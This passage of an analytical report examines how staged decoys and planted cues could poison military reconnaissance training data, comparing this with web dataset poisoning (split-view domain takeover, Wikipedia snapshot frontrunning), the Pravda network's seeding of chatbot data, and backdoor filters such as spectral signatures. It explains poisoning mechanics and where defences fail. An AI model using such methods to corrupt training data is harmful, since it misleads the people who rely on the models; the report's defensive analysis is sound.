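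The same report, as carried by the Press Herald, quoted an American diplomat as saying that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. There were then 16 at the front, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report*. Decoys may explain some of the extra claims, but so could exaggeration or two crews claiming the same target. Russia's defence minister had just ordered his generals to make these launchers a priority, which gave everyone below him a reason to report success.

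Two years later Russia said that it had hit two Patriot air defence launchers near the port of Yuzhne, and the commander of Ukraine's air force replied that they were decoys. *Russia claims to strike two Ukrainian Patriot systems* (2024), a Reuters report in the Oman Daily Observer, included both statements. Each claim served the side that made it, and Ukraine would have said much the same if the launchers had been real.

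The Ukrainian figures can't give a rate either, because ten missiles need not mean ten separate mistakes and nobody has published how many decoys Russian drones filmed and ignored. Such strikes could still lead to wrong labels. Russia collects combat footage to train its target-lock systems, and drone footage of a wooden launcher followed by footage of a missile hitting it would make a very persuasive training example. It is not publicly known whether any such footage has gone into a Russian dataset with the wrong label.

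### When a model proposes the label

Drawing boxes by hand is slow, so large projects often use model-assisted annotation. People label a small set of pictures, and engineers train a model on it. The model draws boxes on a much larger batch of new pictures and proposes a label for each box. People accept, correct or delete the proposals. The engineers add the results to the training set, train a second model and repeat the process. They may also let the program accept high-scoring proposals without human review.

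A few early mistakes can lead to many wrong proposed labels in this loop. Suppose that 20 of the first hand-labelled frames show inflatables, and the labellers mistake 12 for launchers and recognise eight as decoys. The first model therefore gives an inflatable a 60% probability of being a launcher, and proposes "launcher" for all 200 inflatables in the next batch.

Without the model's proposals, the reviewers would have caught 40% of the inflatables, as the first labellers did. With "launcher" already on the screen, they catch only 25%. Another 150 inflatables therefore enter the dataset as launchers, so 162 out of 220 are now mislabelled, and the second model's probability rises to 74%. For the third batch, the engineers save time by accepting every proposal that scores above 70%. If that batch contains 1,000 inflatables, all of them go in as launchers. The dataset then holds 1,162 wrong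 labels on 1,220 pictures of inflatables, and the third model's probability is 95%, up from 60% for the first, although no one has found new evidence that these objects are launchers.

These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on how often the reviewers reject the wrong label. If they had rejected 40%, as they would have unaided, the second model would have stayed at 60% and the program would not have accepted the third batch automatically. If they had rejected 60%, only 92 of the 220 inflatables would carry the wrong label, the second model would favour "decoy", and the loop could spread the correct label just as readily.

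### How readily people accept a proposal

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators lean towards confirming the class that the software proposes. It attributes this to most cases being clear, so people settle into a pace or lose focus. For comparison, the researchers designed a task in which the software shuffles objects of all classes without proposing a class, so annotators have to keep choosing different answers.

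They also used a formula that removes the bias afterwards. Suppose that a share δ of annotators accept whatever the software proposes, while the rest look properly and accept with probability B. The total acceptance rate is then A = δ + (1 − δ)B, which gives

B = (A − δ)/(1 − δ)

If 70% of annotators accept the label "launcher" and δ is 0.4, then B is 0.5, so the picture is much more doubtful than it appears from the votes. The researchers skip the correction when acceptance is below δ, because the annotators then plainly disagree.

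This works against errors caused by haste but not against a good decoy, because if every careful annotator also believes that the inflatable is a launcher, A and B are both 1 whatever the value of δ.

Other evidence suggests that deference is milder. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already annotated, and they showed only a weak tendency to save effort by reporting fewer of its errors. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven. People who disliked AI made more corrections, and although they sometimes changed things that were right, they were more accurate overall. That comparison is less certain because more than half of the annotators didn't answer the questions about attitudes. People could well defer more when labelling reconnaissance images, because a careful reader can find the right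 answer in an emissions table but may not be able to find it in a blurred frame of a launcher.

A senior person's second check may be less independent than it looks. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators tend to agree with reviewers' labels, and that reviewers quickly form an opinion of each annotator's work and may then miss errors. It also describes anchoring, in which an annotator sticks to a first judgement despite evidence against it. These are practical warnings for large labelling projects, not measurements. Someone who has labelled an object a launcher in 30 frames might well do so again in the 31st, even if a visible seam there suggests a decoy.

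### Vision-language models as labellers

Some recent methods need no human labeller. A vision-language model is trained on pictures and text together, so it can look for whatever a user describes in words. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) used such models to label pictures from a short text prompt, then trained small, fast detectors on the result without any human labels. It reported that labelling was 12 to 300 times faster than with Grounding DINO-T, an earlier model for the same job, and more reliable.

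A force with millions of unlabelled frames would probably want to label them with a large model. But when someone asks the model to find missile launchers, it returns whatever looks like one, which can include decoys. The small detector then learns from those labels as if they were correct. The researchers did not test decoys, so it is unknown how often this would happen. A large model could conceivably notice a seam on a decoy that a tired person missed.

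Engineers also use vision-language models to check existing labels. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes one such system for image datasets and contrasts it with older methods such as anomaly detection, which flags items that deviate strongly from the norm. Anomaly detection could catch one truck labelled "launcher" among thousands of correctly labelled trucks, but it would be less likely to catch 1,162 inflatables that nearly all carry the same label. A vision-language model could do better because it draws on knowledge from outside the dataset, though it would add little if the same model had proposed the labels. *AutoVDC* lets users swap in different models, and one with different training might reject labels that the first one proposed.

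### Training on guessed labels

Semi-supervised learning also relies on labels produced by a model. Engineers supply a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, and during training the model predicts labels for the unlabelled pictures and learns from its own predictions. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Nicholas Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this by controlling 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or 50 pictures in 50,000. A clean-label attack on ordinary training with the same goal needed 1% of the labelled data.

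In Carlini's attack, the attacker chooses a target picture and a correctly labelled picture from the class he wants the model to assign to the target. He then adds unlabelled images that blend one into the other in small steps. The first blend is almost identical to the labelled picture, so the model gives it the same label and trains on it. That makes the model more confident in giving the next blend the same label, and this repeats until the target gets that label too. More accurate training methods were more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at spreading labels between similar pictures. Existing poisoning defences were poorly suited to this attack, but Carlini proposed others.

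An army can't build a vehicle that is 70% truck and 30% launcher in every pixel, so this attack counts as tampering. But the weakness in how people handle the data also applies to staged scenes. Teams use unlabelled pictures because nobody has to inspect them one by one. A side that stages vehicles can get them into such a collection by leaving them where a satellite will pass. If a model guesses the labels, an inflatable decoy doesn't have to fool a person. A series of real vehicles with gradually changing disguises might spread a label in a similar way, but nobody appears to have tested that.

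### Wreckage, other sensors and corrections

An engineer on the collecting side could reply that deceptions tend to be discovered. A missile that hits an inflatable leaves scraps of fabric instead of a burnt-out chassis. A second sensor may give a different result, since a rubber balloon without metal reflects radar waves weakly. Agents and captured soldiers may report that a unit's launchers are dummies. Analysts could use any of this evidence to correct the label before the mistake does much harm.

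This is a reasonable point, and NATO's investigation in Kosovo did identify decoys. But *True Blue* describes a team of about 200 people using 15 types of supporting evidence, and they still could not confirm nearly half of just under 2,000 reported strikes. A labelling project with millions of frames can't give each one that kind of attention. In peacetime, labellers also have no wreckage from strikes to check against. As Breaking Defense pointed out, several sensors observing one target can catch deceptions that would fool any one of them, but the Serbs' use of warm water shows that a deceiver can prepare for a second sensor too.

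Even after analysts learn that a target was a dummy, the dataset stays wrong until somebody matches the report to the frames that show the dummy and changes their labels. The model then has to be trained again. Intelligence officers may keep the report secret from the labelling company, and a headquarters that has announced the destruction of a launcher has little incentive to relabel the footage as showing an inflatable dummy.

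There appears to be no published figure for how often corrections to wrong labels reach a training set. The closest thing to a described procedure is a button that let analysts at the US National Security Agency approve or reject a model's output. The button records the analyst's judgment at the time, so an analyst fooled by an inflatable decoy will approve the wrong answer, and the model will learn from that too. A later report from the ground would have to reach the training data some other way.

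Shared data complicates corrections further. An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute advises against using one dataset for several projects, because poisoned data would then affect every system trained on it. If each project keeps its own copy, each copy needs the correction. Ukraine's rule against downloading its battlefield frames could help, since a label corrected on the central platform would be correct for every company's next training run, although the correction would not change models the companies had already trained.

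When analysts approve labels that a model proposes, the same mistake can also be copied within a single dataset. In the inflatables example, suppose a defector reveals that the first 20 frames show decoys, and an engineer corrects the 12 wrong labels among them. The other 1,150 wrong labels remain, and the next model still gives an inflatable a 94% probability of being a launcher. To correct the rest, the engineer would need a record of which labels people chose themselves and which a model proposed.

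## Poisoning of web-scraped datasets as a civilian comparison

Companies that build image and language models take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can post material and wait for a collector to find it. Someone who does this is in much the same position as an army that parks a trailer beside a launcher, since neither has access to the dataset. Most poisoning experiments start with the attacker's examples already in the training set, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two cheap ways for an outsider to get them in.

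### Pictures that change after the list comes out

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, but people who download it get only a list of web addresses and captions. Distributing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user therefore runs a program that fetches every image from its original website, sometimes years after the list came out.

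When a web-scraped dataset is distributed as a list of image addresses and captions, a listed website may have a new owner by the time someone downloads the images. Domain names are leased, and when the holder stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new files from the old addresses. Suppose the list pairs an address with the caption "a bowl of apples" and the domain has lapsed. A buyer can put a picture of a dog at that address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the dog picture with the apple caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who use it see different pictures.

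"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a 2022 check of ten datasets for images on domains that had expired and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the share ranged from a few hundredths of a percent to somewhat under 1%, depending on the dataset (the paper's text and table give slightly different ranges). Older datasets were more exposed: 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, were on expired domains. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because some of its domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile.

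Owning a domain helps an attacker only if people still download the images. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, and those images made up at least half of its requests. They found more than 800 such downloads in six months. They didn't poison any of them, and answered every image request with "not found".

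To measure the effect on a model, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a vision-language model on it. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make an image filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

Like most of the clean-label attacks, each of these targeted one particular picture, but a side that stages scenes for enemy sensors needs to affect more than that. The web attacker also gets wrong labels without fooling anyone, because the old picture's caption stays with the new picture and nobody checks whether they match. In a reconnaissance dataset, the person or program that writes the label is looking at the staged scene, so the staging side has to fool the labeler to get a wrong label.

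Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used the method. In CC3M, an older collection of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although about 180 million of its images had changed and they could inspect only a sample of the domains. *Data Poisoning Primer*, an INSS report by Hershkovitz (2026), lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases. This seems to refer to the same research, in which case nobody poisoned either one.

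### Edits that only have to last until the snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually remove vandalism within minutes. Developers who train on Wikipedia download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, because the live site forbids automated crawling. At the time of the research, English Wikipedia produced a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is in place when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

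The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach an article. The program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would be copied about five hours into the next. The researchers estimated that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the right moment. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

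From these figures, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For the other languages examined, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to poison because their snapshots take less time and proceed at a steadier pace.

The researchers estimated the 6.5% from records of past edits and made no edits of their own. The figure is easiest to understand as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could really alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But an attacker who cared about a single article could try more than once.

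Satellites also pass overhead on a predictable schedule, so a garrison could put the trailer beside the launcher only for those passes, which would make the habit easier to keep up. Unlike a Wikipedia vandal, the garrison doesn't depend on good timing, because no one else will move the trailer.

### Fingerprints, delays and what maintainers have done

The defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one pixel gives a completely different fingerprint. If the maintainers publish a hash of each original image, the download program can hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match.

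The makers of six of the datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash check, off by default, to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

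Checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons, so a strict check would discard 62% of the images still online. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

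For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order over a full day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit would be live for only about a tenth of the day, and about 90% of targeted articles would be copied without it. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day would remove 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

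Maintainers' practice since then has been mixed. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still came without hashes. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by storing the images itself, which is possible because they are out of copyright, but researchers still download other collections from lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that fetched 100,000 images for Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster and accident pictures, and had to work around many dead links. The program rejects partial downloads and error pages disguised as images, but these checks don't ensure that a picture is the one the dataset's makers labelled.

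Wikipedia's snapshots have changed too, though apparently not because of poisoning. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation dropped the mid-month snapshot and released a new set of export files, which it recommended as more stable (Wikimedia, 2026). The file of current articles, which developers commonly use for training, still comes from the old system. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but a bad edit that gets into one stays in the latest copy for longer.

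### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant material for AI models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Its roughly 150 sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that the network's main aim was to influence chatbots. NewsGuard inferred this from outside, but it is plausible because the network publishes so much and seems to do so little to attract human readers.

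Some of the material has reached places where developers collect data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Its later audit, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. One release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even 40,000 pages in a single release would be only 0.002% of it.

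Showing that these pages changed a model is much harder. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, by giving it the opening of a known article to see whether it would produce the rest. It completed a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and did the same with a press release from Chinese state television. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could not use it to test for them. The Breaking Defense opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* lists Pravda, RT and a Chinese operation together and then says a model reproduced "this content", which makes the finding sound broader than it was.

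Getting into the archive was not always enough. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have learned something from them without being able to reproduce them. Common Crawl saved many pages from Glassbridge, the Chinese operation, without their text, because the pages load it with a script that Common Crawl's program doesn't run. An army staging scenes could similarly waste its effort if it doesn't know how the enemy crops the images it collects or which ones it discards.

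NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claims. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

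All 34 citations appeared in answers about obscure claims that ordinary news outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues took this as evidence of a "data void" (a subject on which a chatbot finds little except unreliable material) rather than of successful manipulation. They argued that successful manipulation would have produced citations across all kinds of prompt.

That argument is not entirely convincing, because planted material ought to work best on obscure subjects. A few hundred articles are a tiny share of the millions on the war in Ukraine but could be most of what exists on one supposed laboratory, much as 450 staged pictures are a small part of a dataset but most of its pictures of launchers. The chatbots also had web search, so a citation may show only what they found that day, and neither study provides much evidence about training.

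There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched open training data for Chinese state-coordinated media, ran training experiments and audited commercial models. They found that the commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. That difference could have other causes, which is why the training experiments matter. A government that controls its press for domestic reasons will shape training data even if nobody had AI in mind. The effect therefore meets the learning condition for staging but need not meet the intent condition.

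Some developers have begun to filter such sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for European languages whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. A collecting side can't blacklist the launcher's owner in the same way, because it needs pictures of that owner's equipment.

### How the two cases compare

| | Web-scraped data | Reconnaissance data |
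|---|---|---|
| Who controls the source | Many unrelated people, including whoever buys a lapsed domain | The army that owns the vehicles |
| Can the collector look again? | Yes, and sometimes compare with an older copy | Yes, but the army may have staged that scene too |
| Does a hash help? | Yes, if the file changed after the first copy | Only against later changes to the file |
| Attacker's share | 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 | 0.9% of all images and 90% of launcher images in the invented example |
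| How the attacker learns that it worked | Download logs and tests on public models | Possibly only in war |

The web attacker controls less of the source than an army does, but he can alter his part more precisely. He can set every pixel in a file, so he can use faint patterns that an army can't produce in a garrison yard. The army, however, doesn't have to find a lapsed domain or time an edit so that a snapshot captures it before an editor reverts it, and it can keep the same arrangement for years.

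Collecting data a second time helps most when there is an untampered original to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues could find altered images in CC3M because they had the original files from 2018. The side collecting military images may have no picture of the launcher from before the trailers arrived. If it photographs the same yard again, it will probably see the trailer again, and the repetition will make the association between launcher and trailer look more reliable.

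Hashes are useless against staging because a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, and a staged photograph was already misleading when it was taken. Hashes also fail against some web poisoning. A Wikipedia snapshot that contains a malicious edit will match its own hash, and so will an archived Pravda article.

The shares in the table need careful interpretation, because the web attacker needs very little of the collection for some purposes. His 1,000 images were enough to change the answer for one picture, much as 250 documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. He can also choose captions about a narrow subject and control a large part of the data on it. But he can seldom control nearly a whole class, as the launcher's owner does.

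Feedback is probably the web attacker's greatest advantage. The researchers could see in their server logs when someone was downloading a dataset, and anyone can test a public model, as DFRLab did. If a test shows no effect, the attacker can try something else the following month. An army staging scenes gets no such feedback, so it can't correct a scheme that isn't working. Even for the web attacker, though, download logs don't establish whether the poisoning worked, as Doppelgänger's 10,000 archived pages show.

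Carlini and colleagues therefore give only limited support to the idea of staging. They showed that an outsider can get chosen material into a dataset without breaking into it, and an army would have to do this, among other things. But the datasets they studied had public lists of sources, and no army publishes such a list for its reconnaissance images.

### Public photographs of military vehicles

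The two cases overlap when engineers train a military model on pictures from the web. Liezenga and colleagues' MilCivVeh collection, for instance, consists entirely of such pictures. As a research dataset, it doesn't show what fielded systems learn from, but any force with few pictures of its own has the same reason to use web pictures.

An engineer who downloads vehicle photographs from a list of links is as exposed to split-view poisoning as anyone else. The attacker need not belong to the army whose vehicles are pictured, or own any vehicles. Checking each download against a hash of the original file would stop the attack.

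An army can influence web-scraped images by choosing what the public can photograph, even if the photographers are honest, their newspapers are reputable and the captions are correct. A military parade gives journalists hundreds of clear views of a launcher, all showing fresh paint, a paved street and whatever vehicle the organisers put next in line. The army could plant a cue this way without publishing anything itself. It would get some of the feedback it otherwise lacks by seeing which pictures the newspapers published, but it still wouldn't know whether an enemy had trained on them.

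Public photographs can make the trailer problem better or worse, depending on who controlled the scene. In the launcher example, the model gave a launcher without a trailer a 17% probability. Suppose the engineers add 200 public photographs that resemble their own launcher pictures. If the photographs come from export customers and none includes a trailer, the probability rises to 51%. If the army's press office took them and 180 include a trailer, it rises only to 22%. Both sets would look useful to the engineers, who could tell them apart only if they knew where each picture was taken.

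That calculation treats all launcher pictures as equally useful, which overstates the value of the public ones. Most photographs on the web, like most of those in MilCivVeh, were taken from the ground. A network could learn to recognise the launcher without a trailer in side views but still rely on the trailer in overhead views. Commercial satellite pictures would help more, but governments can restrict those too. In his Breaking Defense article, Mark Ginsberg notes that the US government has pressed satellite companies to limit what they publish and that several have complied.

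Engineers who collect no public pictures may still depend on them, because the general model they fine-tune, or the vision-language model that proposes their labels, has often learned from web images. Carlini and colleagues poisoned a model of that kind with 1,000 images. They didn't test whether the effect would survive fine-tuning on reconnaissance pictures. The engineers would also have no list of the images the model was trained on.

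## What provenance checks and audits can and cannot establish

Provenance is the record of where a data item came from and who has handled it. With good records, an engineer could say which satellite took each launcher picture, on which day, and who has opened the file since. Even if the records were complete and correct for all 500 pictures, the model would still learn to associate launchers with trailers. To discover that association, the engineer has to examine the pictures and test the model.

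### Three questions about a photograph

Someone checking a photograph may want to know whether the file has changed, whether the sensor recorded it at the stated place and time, and whether the scene was what it seemed.

A hash can show whether a file has changed, but an intruder who can alter a picture may be able to replace its stored hash too. A digital signature prevents this because only someone with a secret number, the private key, can produce it, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The private key is 7 and the public key is 3. If a picture's hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and attaches the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then compute 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If an intruder changes the picture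 so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch reveals the change. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

In signed capture, a chip in the camera holds a private key and signs the pixels, time and position as soon as it records them. A valid signature shows that the picture came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since, although a thief who extracts the key can sign anything. The time and position are only as reliable as the camera's clock and navigation receiver, which an enemy might deceive. This is less of a concern for a force using its own satellites, because it knows their orbits. Signed capture helps more with pictures from allies, contractors and the public.

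Neither provenance checks nor audits show whether a scene was staged. A camera that signs its images will put a valid signature on a picture of an inflatable launcher. A picture of a real launcher and its trailer also passes every check, because the file is intact, the satellite was overhead at the recorded time, and both vehicles were in the yard, but the records don't show why the trailer was there.

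### What official guidance covers

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), two other American agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They advise organisations to sign original data, have each person who revises it sign the revision, and log changes in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they recommend stopping the run and auditing the database. These measures defend well against tampering. The agencies also recommend content credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits, but caution that the records alone don't show whether the content is "true".

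NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, newer joint guidance from March 2026 backed by agencies in countries including Japan, Canada and the United States, explains that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. It also warns that poisoning is especially hard to detect when the data is already compromised at the source. One remedy it describes is to track every change to a dataset since its creation, but this can't reveal staging, which happens before the data exists.

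Both documents advise using trusted sources, and the U.S. Naval Institute essay also suggests that developers collect data themselves, which the collecting side has already done with its own satellites. The essay's advice to hide collection methods is more useful here, because an army that can't predict when a sensor will pass has to keep the trailer in place all the time.

NSA and its partners also offer a rule for telling poisoning from drift, the ordinary change in a system's inputs over time. A slow decline in performance suggests drift, and an abrupt one suggests an attacker. This rule would help little against staging. An army could introduce the trailers over a year, and performance on new garrison pictures would probably not decline. The abrupt fall would come when war began and the trailers disappeared, but camouflage, smoke and unfamiliar terrain might by then be lowering the accuracy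 of an unpoisoned model too.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, treats clean-label poisoning as a realistic threat wherever someone other than the attacker labels the data. It calls poisoning aimed at particular inputs "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggests reducing the risk with access controls, data cleaning and proof of provenance. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, a catalogue entry on attacks against space systems, comes closer to covering reconnaissance. It lists biased sampling and corruption of the ground-truth data that engineers use to check their results, but it defines poisoning as inserting crafted examples into a dataset, which is tampering.

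American standards are still developing in this direction. According to the National Law Review, NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of security controls for predictive AI.

### Why foreign garrisons are hard to audit

NSA and its partners suggest cross-checking data against other sources, but that works only if the enemy didn't also control what those sources recorded. A company that finds something odd in its pictures of forklifts can send someone to the warehouse, but a military can't visit an enemy garrison to check its pictures of a launcher, and most of its other sources on the launcher are more pictures of the same yard.

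There are also very few sites to compare. Suppose all five known garrisons keep trailers beside their launchers. If 45% of the army's bases did not do this, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) that five randomly chosen bases all did, so the sample could not rule out that possibility at the usual 95% standard. The five are also unlikely to be a random sample, since they are the ones where the launchers stood in the open.

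Secrecy can prevent people from combining useful facts. An intelligence officer may know from an intercepted message that a headquarters ordered the trailers, and an engineer in another agency may know that the model responds to them. The joint guidance advises restricting access to sensitive data, which is sensible protection against theft but may also keep these two people from sharing what they know.

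### Two models with the same score

Suppose again that the engineers test on 100 randomly chosen pictures from their launcher set, 90 with a trailer and 10 without. Two very different models could get the same score.

| | Found with a trailer | Found without one | Score on the test set | Found in war, with no trailers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the vehicle | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
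| Model that relies on the trailer | 99% | 19% | 91% | 19% |

If the pass mark is 90%, both models pass, but ten pictures of lone launchers would be enough to tell them apart. The model that relies on the trailer would find about two of the ten. A model that found 91% of lone launchers, and whose misses were independent, would find two or fewer less than once in a million tests.

Someone has to count those ten pictures separately, but the labellers had no reason to record trailers. Even if the engineers split their results by season, camera angle and garrison, both models might look equally good in every group.

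One older method makes this problem worse. As NIST describes it, the method adds training examples one at a time and rejects any that lower the model's accuracy. Pictures of launchers with trailers would raise accuracy on a test set full of trailers, so the method would keep those pictures.

### Filters that look for unusual pictures

Many data-cleaning methods assume that poisoned examples differ from the ordinary examples around them, but in the launcher class, most of the ordinary examples are staged.

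Spectral signatures, a filter of this kind, takes the network's internal features for all the pictures in one class and finds the direction in which they vary most. It scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction and removes the pictures with the highest scores. Suppose that direction reflects only whether a trailer is present, with a value of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Trailers appear in 90% of the launcher pictures, so the average is 0.9. A picture with a trailer scores 0.1² = 0.01 and one without scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the filter would remove the launchers without trailers. If it removed all 50, the model's probability for a launcher without a trailer would fall from 17% to almost nothing.

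The filter works as intended when the planted cue is rare. If only 5% of the class had trailers, those pictures would score about 0.90 and the others 0.0025. Activation clustering has the same weakness when the cue is common. It divides each class's features into two groups, and engineers often treat an unusually small group as suspect. In the original example, that group would be the 50 pictures without trailers.

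In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared these filters with their own method on CIFAR-10. In each test they cleaned the poisoned training set, trained a new network, and measured its accuracy on test images carrying the trigger. A network trained on the uncleaned data scored about 87% on ordinary images, so a successful filter should bring accuracy on triggered images close to that.

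| Clean-label attack and poisoned share | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images with a pattern, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Altered images with a pattern, 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| Pattern alone, 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| Pattern alone, 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 85% |

In the first two rows, the attackers also altered the images to make them harder to classify, so that the network would rely more on the pattern. In the last two rows, they only added the pattern, which is closer to staging. With a 10% share, activation clustering barely helped, and spectral signatures recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy.

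These filters still did much better than expected from the launcher calculation, probably because the pattern was the same in every image and distinguished a limited group of examples from the rest. But NIST reports that Severi and colleagues found both spectral signatures and activation clustering ineffective against clean-label poisoning of malware detectors.

Other tools inspect the trained model instead of the data. Some search for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different pictures. These tools are generally built to find a fixed pattern, but the trailer varies in position and appearance. They also look for something an attacker adds, so they aren't designed to detect that a model misses a launcher when something is absent.

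### Tracing a prediction back to its training pictures

An influence estimate measures how much a prediction would change if a particular picture had not been in the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues built their method on this idea. For images that share a feature, such as a red square, they defined g(k) as the average model output when exactly k training images have it. The feature's strength is then

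s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The researchers assumed that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset and removed the examples that appeared to support it. A feature's strength is how much the average output rises when one more training image contains it, so if ten images with red squares give an average of 2.0 and eleven give 2.3, the strength at ten is 0.3. To estimate the influence of every image, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, usually training each one on a random half of CIFAR-10.

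The method recovered 85% accuracy in the test that spectral signatures handled worst. It could easily fail on the launcher dataset, however, because it can miss a cue that is too common. In one experiment with wrong labels, 5% of the images were poisoned, and half of those were enough to teach the network the trigger completely. Adding another poisoned image changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A poisoned image ranked above a clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers raised this to 99% by training each network on 30% of the data instead of half. A random half of the launcher pictures would include about 225 with trailers, still 90% of the class, so removing half of the data might make little difference there too.

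The launcher could also look like a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare breed of dog as an example of a strong feature, because each new picture of one quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, and a rare launcher is much the same. Their usual rule of removing the top 10% of examples would discard 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures, ten times the number that show a launcher. Engineers would choose a lower limit, but they would still need another way to separate the pictures that teach the model about missile tubes from those that teach it about trailers, and these are mostly the same pictures.

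Influence estimates are more useful after a failure. If the model misses a lone launcher in war, engineers could trace the error to the training images that influenced it most and see what those images have in common. NIST calls this "poison forensics".

### Removing the launcher, then the trailer

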